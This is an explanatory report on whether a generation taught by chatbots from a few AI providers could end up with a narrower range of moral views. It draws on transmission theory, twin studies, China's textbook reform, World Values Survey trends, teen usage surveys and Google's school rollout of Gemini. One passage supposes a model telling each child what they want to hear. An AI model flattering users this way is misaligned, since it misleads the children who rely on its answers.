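# Would a generation taught by a few AI models hold a narrower range of moral views?

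## The question and the terms it needs

Children in many countries now use chatbots for schoolwork, advice and company. These chatbots have many brand names, but most run on language models from a few companies. Children whose parents agree on very little may therefore get their answers from the same source. Nobody yet knows whether this will leave a generation with a narrower range of moral views than earlier generations had.

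Suppose two ten-year-olds, Anna and Ben, have each promised to spend Saturday with a grandmother, and each has a friend who suddenly needs help that day. Anna's parents believe people must keep their promises even when it hurts, while Ben's believe that friends come first and that a grandmother will understand. Both children ask the same chatbot whether it is wrong to break a promise to help a friend. Both get much the same reply, that it depends on how badly the friend needs help and whether the child can call the grandmother beforehand.

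Many aunts would give that reply too, but each would give it to a few nieces and nephews, while a popular model may give it to millions of children. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character that the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message. They reason that because so many people write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". They also name the danger this report examines, "a homogenization of views".

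Anna and Ben are old enough to have their own moral reasons, which such a reply could influence. Big Think describes an experiment in which three- and five-year-olds judged puppets that had broken promises. All the children disapproved, though less when the puppet had a good excuse. The three-year-olds mostly described what had happened ("He didn't bring his toy"). The five-year-olds cited the promise itself or a competing duty, such as helping a friend with homework.

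### What would count as narrowing

The question is whether people who grow up with tutors built on a few models will differ less from one another in their moral outlooks than people in earlier cohorts did at the same age. The comparison has to hold age constant because people's views also change as they get older. A *moral outlook* is a person's settled pattern of moral judgements and of priorities among values, so a single decision is at most a small piece of evidence about it. A *cohort* is a set of people born in the same span of years, who meet the same influences at the same ages. A *tutor* is any chatbot that a child uses for learning, advice or company, whatever product it comes in. A *provider* is the company that trains the underlying model, which may be used in many products.

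*Spread* means how far the moral views in a group differ. Researchers usually measure it by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a member's view and the group's average. *Convergence* is a fall in spread. A toy example helps distinguish it from two other changes that are easily confused with it. Suppose five children rate, from 0 to 10, how wrong it is to break a promise in order to help a friend.

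| | Ratings | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tutor | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.8 |
| The average moves | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.8 |
| The spread shrinks | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Only the reasons become alike | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.8 |

If the average moral view shifts but the spread stays the same, a newspaper would probably report that "AI is changing children's morals". It might be right, but the children would disagree with one another as much as before. If the spread shrinks around an unchanged average, a poll that publishes only averages won't show the change. Real changes will usually combine the two, so readers need to see both the average and the spread.

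The case in the last row is the hardest to detect, because a survey of verdicts would give the same results for it as for the first. Anna might still think that she should keep her promise and Ben that he should break his, but both now defend their choice by weighing the friend's need against the grandmother's disappointment. Anna's family would have said that a promise is not the kind of thing one weighs. This is not strictly convergence, because the verdicts are as far apart as ever, but neither Anna nor Ben now reasons about promises as her family did.

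Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, part of a textbook on child development, explains that much of the research on moral development has looked at how children think through a conflict, because the same act can come from good or bad intentions. There is some reason to expect chatbots to affect how people reason. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) treats sameness of reasoning separately from sameness of language or perspective. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), on AI agents that take part in group discussions of moral questions, concludes that their educational value lies in structuring how people reason rather than in settling what they decide. That paper is hopeful because a teacher can give the agent a critical persona when a discussion has too little disagreement, but a child alone with a default chatbot has no teacher to do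 this.

Variety within a country is also distinct from variety between countries, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose three people in one country hold views at 1, 3 and 5 on the same scale, and three people in another hold views at 5, 7 and 9. The spread inside each country is 1.6, and the spread across all six people is 2.6. Now suppose both national averages move to 5 while the gaps within each country stay the same, so that each country has a 3, a 5 and a 7. People in each country still disagree with one another as much as before, but the spread across all six has dropped to 1.6.

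Interviews with Saudi parents and teachers show how the range of moral views could begin to narrow. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reports their worry that young people take religious and moral questions to chatbots and get answers that contradict their family's. One parent allowed Google for such questions but not ChatGPT. A child who finds many conflicting sources through a search may feel lost and ask a parent, but may stop looking after getting one fluent answer from a chatbot. If some Saudi children accept a foreign answer and others reject it, the views in a Saudi classroom would become more varied in the short run. The average Saudi child's views would also move closer to those of the average child in other places where the same model is used.

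### Why the question comes up in debates about the future

Much of the interest in this question comes from people who think about humanity's long-term prospects. Many of them want to make advanced AI safe first and leave the hardest questions of value for later, when there is time to think. Askell and colleagues follow a similar order for a single model. For the current period, they rank safety, meaning not undermining human oversight of AI, above ethics more broadly, and they treat ethics as an open field of inquiry.

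The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted the most ambitious version, the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps. The entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum collects estimates of its length that range from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, now presents the long reflection as one form of "viatopia", a state from which humanity is well placed to reach an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like.

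Any plan like this leaves the most important decisions to other people, some now at school and most not yet born, and so assumes that they will be fit to make them. Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* questions that assumption. It suggests that even AI systems that do what their users want might unintentionally corrupt human values, for instance by putting people in new situations faster than their moral development can follow. A narrowing of moral views would be harder to notice than the failure Dai describes. The people deliberating later might all be thoughtful and well informed, yet the group might still lack someone who would have objected had moral views stayed more varied.

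Askell and colleagues would rather begin from a world about as diverse and balanced in power as today's than take a more centralised path, even one built on values that sound appealing now. If chatbots reduce that diversity while work on safety continues, the world will be less diverse than the starting point they wanted.

### The chain from models to a generation

For tutors to narrow a cohort's moral views, four things have to be true together.

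1. A few models stand behind most of the tutors that the cohort uses.
2. Those models give similar answers to moral questions, whoever is asking.
3. The answers change children's moral outlooks, and the change lasts.
4. Nothing else in the children's lives puts back as much variety as the tutors take out.

Convergence by this route needs all four conditions. If Anna's and Ben's tutors came from unrelated providers and gave different answers about promises, the children's views could stay apart or move further apart. The same could happen if a single model tailored its answers to what each child wanted to hear, telling Anna that promises are sacred and Ben that friends come first, since they would in effect have different tutors. If the children ignored the reply and did what their parents would have done, the spread of views would not change. And if the reply did sway them, but family, friends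 or a congregation pulled their views apart again over the following years, the cohort may reach adulthood as varied as any other.

The links are also matters of degree. If nothing else changed, a tutor that moved every child a tenth of the way towards one common answer would reduce the spread of their answers by a tenth, leaving most of their disagreement in place.

In this report, "a few models" means a few independent sources of values, because counting brand names, or even models, can mislead. Twenty models that had all learned their answers from one predecessor would count as close to one source.

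### How a language model acquires values

A language model is a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. It learns to do this in pre-training, the first stage of its training, from a vast body of human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in this stage to simulate all sorts of characters, because predicting the next line of a quarrel or a sermon well requires some grasp of the person speaking. At this point the model has no single moral outlook to pass on, since it can continue the speech of people with very different morals.

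Later stages of training, together called post-training, select and refine one character, the "Assistant" that replies to users' questions. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and then use preference optimisation, in which it learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Some providers also write down the character they want. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to generate example conversations and rankings of responses for training. The model therefore learns the constitution largely through this training data.

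The choice of training examples greatly affects the values a model expresses. Here, "values" need only mean a stable pattern in the model's answers, with no claim about an inner life. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics to models at many points during post-training, and used another model to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. The researchers trained the same small Llama 3 model on two different sets of examples. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after about 9 percent of the training steps. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, the neutral share barely changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Later training on standard preference data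 had little effect on the model's values, because the better and worse replies in that data mostly expressed the same values. When the researchers built comparisons whose replies did differ in values, this later training could shift the model too.

Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid contested questions. If so, this way of handling moral questions passed from one company's model to another's through chat logs.

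Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of inheritance in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States, and trained models on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from only one group's answers to only the other's. On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. For example, a model trained on a 70–30 mixture gives the more common answer more than 70 percent of the time. When the models reasoned before answering, as many current systems do, the exaggeration largely disappeared, but they still leaned the same way as the mixture. Liu and colleagues then used the trained models to teach smaller ones, a common technique called distillation. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings even from material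 that contained no explicit opinion questions.

So a provider can unintentionally teach a morality and unknowingly inherit one. Developers also lack full control when they try to shape a character on purpose. Anthropic admits that even the people shaping the Assistant do not fully know who it is, because its personality also depends on associations left over from pre-training. Marks and colleagues present their account as one important part of the explanation. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, leaves open whether the account will still fit as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

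### Why the evidence is indirect

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anna and Ben, who are ten, would have been six then. No cohort that has had AI tutors since starting school has grown up yet, so nobody has been able to compare the spread of its adult views with that of an earlier cohort.

Researchers have to study the links one at a time instead, mostly using indirect evidence. Usage figures show which products children open, but little about what they take from them. Tests of models' answers compare the models, not the people who grew up consulting them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports two pre-registered studies of whether chatbots with a built-in moral stance shift people's moral inclinations, and whether the shift lasts for weeks. Checking for an effect after weeks is a demanding test for a persuasion experiment, but weeks are a very short part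 of a childhood. Most of what is known about what keeps people's views different comes from generations that had no chatbots.

Waiting will not by itself answer the question, because the models that teach children keep changing. A child who starts school this year will probably have used many models by the age of eighteen, each trained somewhat differently. A study that followed that child from today would produce results in the late 2030s, and by then providers will have retired most of the models it covered.

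## What kept earlier generations' moral views varied

Earlier generations also had shared teachers. Churches, state schools and television taught the same lessons to millions of children, who still grew up to disagree about divorce, obedience and much else. To claim that children with AI tutors will hold a narrower range of moral views, one has to know how varied those views were before and what kept them varied.

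### Who learns from whom

In 1981 the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman published a mathematical theory of how culture spreads. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* entry credits them with distinguishing three routes. Children learn from their parents in vertical transmission, people learn from peers of their own generation in horizontal transmission, and they learn from older people other than their parents in oblique transmission. Oblique transmission includes both an aunt teaching two nieces and a preacher teaching a congregation of thousands, so it helps to treat one-to-many transmission, where one source teaches many learners, as a separate route. In *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission*, Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues (1982) argue that each route affects the stability of a cultural trait differently.

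In an imaginary village of a hundred families, sixty think, like Anna's parents, that a promise binds whatever happens, and forty think, like Ben's, that friends come first. If every child copies its parents, the next generation splits sixty to forty again. If each child copies an older villager picked at random, the split will shift a little each generation, but both views will probably survive for a long time. If all the children copy the one schoolteacher, the whole village agrees within a generation. If the next schoolteacher takes the opposite view, the whole village changes sides a generation later. One-to-many transmission makes groups uniform and also lets them change fast, because one person passes a view to everyone.

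Suppose there are fifty such villages, each with its own schoolteacher. Neighbours no longer disagree, but the villages differ from one another as much as their teachers do. Shared teaching can therefore remove variety within groups while preserving or even increasing it between them. The amount of variety that survives overall depends on the number of independent teachers.

Learning from parents can also reduce variety. If views lie on a scale and each child settles midway between two parents who paired up at random, the spread falls by almost 30 percent in a generation. Couples usually resemble each other more than random pairs would, which slows the blending. *Model 6*, an online tutorial that simulates the 1981 models, includes this case. Children also misunderstand their parents, rebel against them and have experiences of their own, all of which adds variety back.

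### What families pass on, and how long it lasts

Children often share their parents' views, and both genes and upbringing could explain why. Twin studies try to separate the two. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, but twins of both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins agree more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra agreement to genes.

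Suppose that on some moral question the correlation between twins is 0.6 for identical pairs and 0.4 for fraternal pairs. Halving the shared genes lowers the correlation by 0.2, so genes as a whole account for twice that, or 40 percent of the variation in views. The shared home accounts for the rest of the identical twins' correlation, or 20 percent of the variation. The remaining 40 percent comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

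The Scientist's *Are politics in your DNA?* describes an early study of more than 4,500 twin pairs, which suggested that family resemblance in social attitudes was mostly genetic. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues combined data that followed twins through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins to study how the balance of genetic and family influences changes with age. They found that the family environment mattered in adolescence, but its influence faded after people left home.

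Critics say the twin method is biased towards finding genetic influence, for instance because people may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) used a new source of data to test purely environmental explanations of twins' ideological similarity, and found little support for them. Genes therefore probably contribute something, though the exact percentages remain open to dispute.

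If these findings are roughly right, some variety comes from temperament, and two children can learn different things from the same lesson. Families may also contribute less to adult variety than one would guess. In the example above, the spread would fall by only about a tenth if every home had the same moral influence and nothing else changed.

I would be wrong, however, to infer from this that teaching is weak.

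Twin studies explain differences between people, so they cannot detect an influence that affects everyone equally. If a television series had raised every Australian twin's score on a scale by two points, the correlations would not have changed. Some of the influence these studies attribute to genes may also work through people's choices, as when a cautious child picks cautious friends and books. If there were a narrower range of friends and books to choose from, the variety that results from those choices could shrink too.

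The fading of family influence fits with research on the "impressionable years". Krosnick and Alwin's 1989 study is a standard reference for the idea that attitudes change most easily in late adolescence and early adulthood. Young adults might change their minds more because more happens to them, or because they give new information more weight. *Opening "Openness to Change"* used the Watergate scandal of the 1970s to separate these explanations, because exposure to it could be held constant across ages. Young people were still more sensitive to the scandal.

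So what an AI tutor teaches a ten-year-old may fade, as much of the family's influence does. But a student who moves out and no longer talks with family every day can keep using the chatbot during the years when views are easiest to change.

### When a state rewrites the textbook

Of the precedents that have been measured well, a shared textbook is the closest to a shared tutor. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high-school Politics curriculum, province by province, with the stated aim of shaping students' ideology. Every province except Shanghai used the same books, and the college entrance exam tested their content. The chair of the committee that rewrote the textbook expected it to "influence an entire generation of young people".

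Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. Within a province, students who had started high school a year apart could have studied entirely different textbooks. The researchers compared the difference in answers between these year groups with the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not switched textbooks that year. For example, if trust in officials rose by 0.3 points where the books changed and by 0.1 where they did not, the estimated effect of the new books would be 0.2 points. About 94 percent of the students identified the textbook cover that the researchers expected for their province and year.

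| Attitude | What the government wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government officials | More trust | Trust rose, and students saw bribery as less common and less effective |
| Democracy | Support for "socialist democracy" | Students rated China as more democratic and were warier of unconstrained democracy |
| Markets | Support for a strong state role | Students became more sceptical of free markets |
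| National and ethnic identity | A shared identity that includes minorities | No statistically clear change |
| Environment | More concern | No statistically clear change, with a tendency in the opposite direction |

The attitudes that changed typically moved by 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation. A shift in the middle of that range would move a student from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to about the 56th. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of students who adopted the desired view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8 percent, and more than a quarter of the outcomes had rates above 20 percent. Earlier research had estimated a rate of roughly 3 to 8 percent for Fox News.

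VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, a summary whose figures match an earlier draft of the study, reports that the new curriculum moved beliefs about Chinese democracy by about 25 percent of a standard deviation, while having parents in the Communist Party made a difference of only 10 percent of a standard deviation. Party membership is a crude measure of what parents teach, though, so the comparison probably understates parents' influence.

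The change was also fast, as the village example would suggest. Attitudes jumped with the first year group to use the new books, with almost no sign of a trend beforehand. The oldest students had finished high school about four years before the survey, so the effect lasted at least into university.

The main results concern average views, so they do not establish that students' views converged. Two details suggest that much of the disagreement survived. First, the effect did not differ significantly between students whose parents belonged to the party and those whose parents did not, or between students who followed foreign media and those who did not. If all students' views shifted by the same amount, the spread would not change. Second, when students rated their trust in various institutions from 1 to 5, at least some students chose each answer under both curricula. For local government,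 3 remained the most common answer, while the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points.

The sample may be unrepresentative, since only 18.6 percent of the university's undergraduates completed the survey. When the team later gave a paper version to 347 students who had not answered online, the effects were in the same direction for eight of twelve groups of questions. Peking University students are also unusual. They learn textbooks exceptionally well, which could inflate the effect, but they have a reputation for liberal and critical views, which could reduce it.

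Most of the attitudes were political rather than moral, which is a larger problem for the present question. Trust in the police, for example, is partly a belief about how the police behave. The textbooks had no clear success in changing concern for the environment or attitudes towards minorities, which are closer to moral priorities. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, and that the new books did not emphasise it much.

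Governments have also used compulsory schooling to turn many peoples into one nation, as in nineteenth-century Prussia and France. The effects are hard to isolate because schools usually change when much else is changing. Clots-Figueras and Masella's 2013 study of Catalonia compared cohorts with different exposure to Catalan education, but Cantoni and colleagues point out that it measured the combined effect of a new language of instruction and new content, during a period of broad political change. They also cite Fouka's (2014) finding that policies meant to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century backfired. A common teacher can push a minority further from the majority when families see it as hostile.

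### What four decades of surveys show

The World Values Survey, which has questioned adults in repeated waves since 1981, is the best long record of the world's values. Jackson and Medvedev analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022 in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average answer and then the spread of those averages.

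That spread rose for 27 of the 40 questions, most sharply for those about tolerance and individual freedom. It more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable and grew by 42 percent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of respondents who chose obedience as important fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

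One explanation is that countries' values are changing in the same direction at different speeds. *Cultures and Persons* summarises research in which "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience, rose in almost all the nations sampled, but fastest in knowledge economies. If so, the slower countries might eventually catch up. The Pakistani figures for obedience don't fit this explanation well, and neither does a comparison between Hong Kong and Canada. Income per person roughly doubled in both between 2000 and 2020, yet the gap in their acceptance of homosexuality grew by half.

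Satellite television and the internet also spread during these decades, so worldwide media did not make the world's values converge. Jackson and Medvedev note that people often prefer national or regional programmes, and that there is no clear evidence that foreign media lead audiences to accept foreign values. Education may be different. They cite an analysis in which people around the world with more schooling were culturally closer to the United States. This is only a correlation, but it may be more relevant to AI tutors than the evidence on media, because tutoring is more like schooling than like watching a film.

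The divergence had slowed before chatbots arrived. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values grew further apart between the first two decades but did not change significantly between the last two. Neighbouring countries had meanwhile grown more alike. If a later survey finds countries converging, AI will be only one possible explanation.

Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement grew within some countries and shrank within others, with no general trend. They also found that countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to hold values further from the rest of the world's. Sweden and Norway have moved towards consensus on one set of values, and China and Ghana on different ones. People in India and South Africa disagree more among themselves, and their average values are closer to the world's. The pattern resembles the villages with separate schoolteachers,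 although the survey data don't establish that teaching produced it.

Earlier generations' moral views therefore varied both within and between countries, and the variation between countries grew for much of the period since 1981. A shared AI tutor could reduce either kind of variation. A tutor used worldwide would especially threaten the differences between countries, which survived national schoolbooks because each country wrote its own.

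This baseline is imperfect because each wave mixes adults of all ages, while the question here requires comparing cohorts at the same age. The 40 questions also leave out much of morality, including what Anna and Ben should do about their grandmothers. The World Values Survey's eighth wave is dated 2024–2026. An eighteen-year-old who answers it in 2026 was about fourteen when ChatGPT appeared, so they learned to read before it existed but have had chatbots available throughout their impressionable years so far.

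## How many children share how few models

Most American teenagers use chatbots, and more than nine in ten of those users use ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. It reported that December that 64 percent used chatbots and 28 percent used them daily. Of all those surveyed, 59 percent used OpenAI's ChatGPT, 23 percent Google's Gemini, 20 percent Meta AI and 3 percent Anthropic's Claude.

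If you picked two teenage chatbot users at random, the chance that both use ChatGPT would be about 85 percent. That is a lot of overlap for children who may have different schools, religions and parents. But one might talk to ChatGPT every night and the other might have used it only twice, for algebra.

### What children use chatbots for

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports what teenagers in the same survey did with chatbots. The most common uses were searching for information (57 percent of all teenagers), schoolwork (54 percent) and fun (47 percent). About a fifth got news from chatbots, 16 percent had casual conversations with them, and 12 percent had sought emotional support or advice.

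Moral influence may depend heavily on what a child uses a chatbot for. A chatbot that helps with quadratic equations has little opportunity to teach morals, but one that advises a girl on whether to forgive her friend can hardly avoid it. If moral influence came only through emotional support and advice, it could currently reach about one in eight American teenagers, or more than two million of the roughly 21 million people in this age group.

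Counting only personal advice probably underestimates how many teenagers get moral guidance from chatbots. At least about four in ten had used chatbots to research a topic, and school topics include slavery, war and euthanasia. A summary of a novel has to describe what the characters did to one another, and its wording can make the same act sound cruel or understandable. None of the categories above separates moral questions from others, so the share of teenagers who get moral guidance from chatbots is unknown.

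Teenagers also vary widely in how much they use chatbots for schoolwork. Ten percent did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21 percent did some, 23 percent did a little, and 45 percent had not used chatbots for it at all. Teenagers seem fairly open to AI as a teacher. When McClain and colleagues asked whether AI would do various tasks better or worse than people, teaching a skill was the only task for which more teenagers chose "better" (about a third) than "worse" (about a quarter).

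Students' use of AI for schoolwork has grown quickly. According to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*, Pew's earlier surveys found that 13 percent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26 percent in 2024. Those surveys asked only about ChatGPT, so part of the increase to 54 percent comes from the later survey's broader question.

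Ten-year-olds like Anna and Ben are too young for Pew's sample. Asking their parents would be an imperfect substitute, because only about half of the parents surveyed said their teenager used chatbots, while 64 percent of the teenagers said they did.

The best international figures come from PISA, the test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The 2025 round covered more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. In the results, published in September 2026, the OECD reports that 46 percent of students in its member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. PISA's question is more relevant here than Pew's because students probably learn more from regular use than from a single try.

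Cooperativa.cl's *Uno de cada dos estudiantes chilenos usa IA en sus tareas* (2026) reports from PISA data that one in two students in Chile, an OECD member, uses AI for schoolwork and that only 6 percent never or almost never do. These figures can both be right only if the first counts regular users and many other students use AI occasionally. The students used chatbots mainly for research, summaries of readings and written assignments.

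PISA is a poor check on Pew's American numbers. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, urges particular caution with the US questionnaire results and reports that the US sample missed at least one of the study's standards.

The type of use seems to matter even for school results. The OECD found that students who used AI for specific tasks such as summarising or drafting scored about 20 points lower in science than students who did not, a gap of around a year of schooling. Students who used AI weekly for general purposes scored about the same as non-users. These are correlations, and students who struggle may be more likely to ask for help with a draft.

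Parents who ask their children about school might offset the influence of AI tutors, but fewer parents now ask regularly. In a speech launching the PISA results, the OECD's secretary-general, Cormann (2026), said that 71 percent of students had parents who asked about their school day at least once a week, down from 77 percent in 2022. Nobody has shown that chatbots caused the drop.

### When schools choose the tutor

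A teenager at home can choose between ChatGPT and other chatbots, but a school system can choose one for all its pupils, and a government can choose one for a whole country.

Google has the strongest position in American schools. According to the parents' complaint cited in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), about 80 percent of American classrooms use Chromebooks, Google's cheap laptops, and more than 150 million students worldwide use Google's products. SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026) gives the same 150 million as the number of students and teachers using just one product, Google Classroom, so the figure is only a rough indication of size.

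On 10 August 2026, Google began automatically turning on its Gemini chatbot in Classroom for students of all ages. Before then, according to SmarterArticles, it did so only for students aged eighteen and over. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) includes a photograph of a social studies class in Plymouth, Ohio, trying the Gemini app for the first time on 28 August and learning how to prompt it.

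Several governments have made agreements with AI companies. Estonia began a national programme called AI Leap in September 2025, initially aimed at about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI announced an agreement with El Salvador to bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than a million public-school pupils over two years. In January 2026, OpenAI announced Education for Countries, a scheme through which governments bring its tools into schools and universities.

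Announcements usually count the pupils a programme is meant to reach, and the number a chatbot actually influences may be much smaller. Before it can influence a pupil, the school needs devices and accounts, the pupil has to log in, and the conversation has to turn to something with moral content. Adding up announcements would also count some pupils twice, since Estonia has its own programme and was among the first countries to join OpenAI's.

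School districts also change their plans. Chicago's district intended to give its high-school students Gemini this school year but dropped the plan in August, though it kept an AI-assisted literacy tool for younger children (Eng 2026, *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*). A count of Gemini users based on the original plan would have been wrong by the first week of term.

### The dispute over Google Search

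New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles bans students in every grade from using AI on school devices (ABC News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, 2026). Both districts want to use the year to write policies.

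Google changed course on 3 November, announcing that Gemini, Gemini in Classroom, Gemini Notebook and Google Search would be "entirely off" for school pupils until administrators turned them on (Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). It plans to make the change in January, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026).

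The inclusion of Search caused most of the anger. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, told the New York Times that search and AI are "deeply integrated", and that students whose schools ban AI will not have access to Google Search.

A list of search results can lead a child to many sources with conflicting moral views, while AI Overview, the summary Google places above the results, gives one answer written by its Gemini model. Children can still scroll down to the list, and some will. But if schools can no longer get the list without the summary, Google search becomes another way for pupils to get answers from Gemini.

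District officials and politicians objected quickly. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) quotes Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, who called the move a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was among the critics who accused Google of pressuring schools to use AI, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026). Los Angeles had disabled AI Overview on school devices by mid-November, probably with a third-party tool, and Fairfax County in Virginia developed a plug-in that removes the summaries. Other districts are considering different search engines.

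On 1 December, parents from eight states sued Google in a federal court in Texas. They are not seeking money, only an order removing Gemini from Google's education products. Three Democratic members of Congress also wrote to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to ask for an investigation. They argue that Google is using its dominance in search to get ahead of the many other companies that offer AI tutoring.

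Google replied that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms. This is partly true, since under the November rule pupils get Gemini at school only if an administrator allows it, which is stricter than the August default. But the rule also makes refusing harder, because a head teacher who would happily do without a chatbot may turn on the whole package, including the chatbot, so that pupils can look things up.

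It is hard to judge how much the restrictions reduce children's use of the same few models. They apply to school devices and accounts, and most teenagers have a phone. Some pupils in Los Angeles will use chatbots less this year, while others will ask at home what they would have asked in class, probably using ChatGPT and without a teacher nearby. Pew's survey took place a year before the moratoriums, so it doesn't measure their effect. The moratoriums are also temporary, and a district that spends the year writing an AI policy presumably expects to allow some AI afterwards.

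### Counting providers instead of products

Many of the dozens of tutoring apps available to parents run on models from a few companies. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons, launched its tutor Khanmigo in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4. Snapchat's My AI and the Microsoft chatbot now called Copilot launched the same year, also on OpenAI's technology. A child who used Khanmigo for homework, My AI for chatting and Copilot for searching would have been using OpenAI's models for all three at the time.

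A simple count of providers would mislead in the opposite way, because it treats a start-up with a thousand users as equal to OpenAI. The *effective number of providers* avoids this by giving large providers more weight. To calculate it, take each provider's share of children's conversations, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The sum of squares is the chance that two conversations picked at random come from the same provider. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is. With four equal providers, the chance is one in four, so the effective number is 4. When the shares are unequal, the effective number is lower than the number of providers.

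Suppose children in some country use ten tutoring products equally often. Six run on a model from provider A, three on a model from provider B and one on a model from provider C. The shares in this table are invented.

| What is counted | Shares of conversations | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Ten with 10% each | 0.10 | 10 |
| Providers | A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | 0.46 | 2.2 |
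| Providers, after ten start-ups replace C | A 60%, B 30%, ten with 1% each | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Sources of values, if B's model learned its values from A's | A and B 90%, C 10% | 0.82 | 1.2 |

The ten brands are equivalent to little more than two providers. Replacing C with ten start-ups raises the plain count from three to twelve but hardly changes the effective number, because 90 percent of conversations still go to A and B. The last row matters most for moral views, since models can pick up values from one another's outputs.

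Pew's percentages can't be used in the formula because they are not shares of total use. The figures for the four products add up to 105 percent of teenagers, but only 64 percent use any chatbot, so the average user must use at least 1.6 of them. The percentages also count a teenager who opens Gemini once a month the same as one who talks to ChatGPT for an hour a day. A proper calculation would need each provider's share of children's conversations, preferably those that touch on moral matters. The companies could estimate this from their own records, at least for users whose ages they know.

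The effective number of providers may also understate the variety that children meet, because a company that builds a tutor on a rented model can add its own instructions. A Catholic publisher and a secular one could get the same model to talk about promises in different ways.

It may also be too high, because variety among providers makes children differ from one another only to the extent that they rely on different providers. If every child divided their conversations equally among three providers, the effective number would be 3, but all the children would have met the same mixture. Pew's overlapping figures suggest that many children use more than one provider and that nearly all of them use ChatGPT.

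### Different models in different countries

Most of these figures come from countries where American chatbots are easy to get. The OECD's 46 percent excludes China, which is not a member. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and children there use domestic ones such as ByteDance's Doubao or products built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", much as the Politics textbooks had to serve the state's aims. Pupils in mainland China are therefore unlikely to learn from the same models as pupils in the United States.

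Suppose two countries of equal size each have a single provider and the two providers are unrelated, as with the villages that have separate schoolteachers. The effective number is 1 within each country and 2 for the pair.

National agreements can push in this direction even when the supplier is American. If xAI's agreement with El Salvador works as announced, Grok will become the main tutor in the country's public schools, and the effective number of providers there will probably fall. The worldwide number could rise slightly if Grok has a smaller share elsewhere. An agreement with OpenAI would instead add another country's pupils to the largest group.

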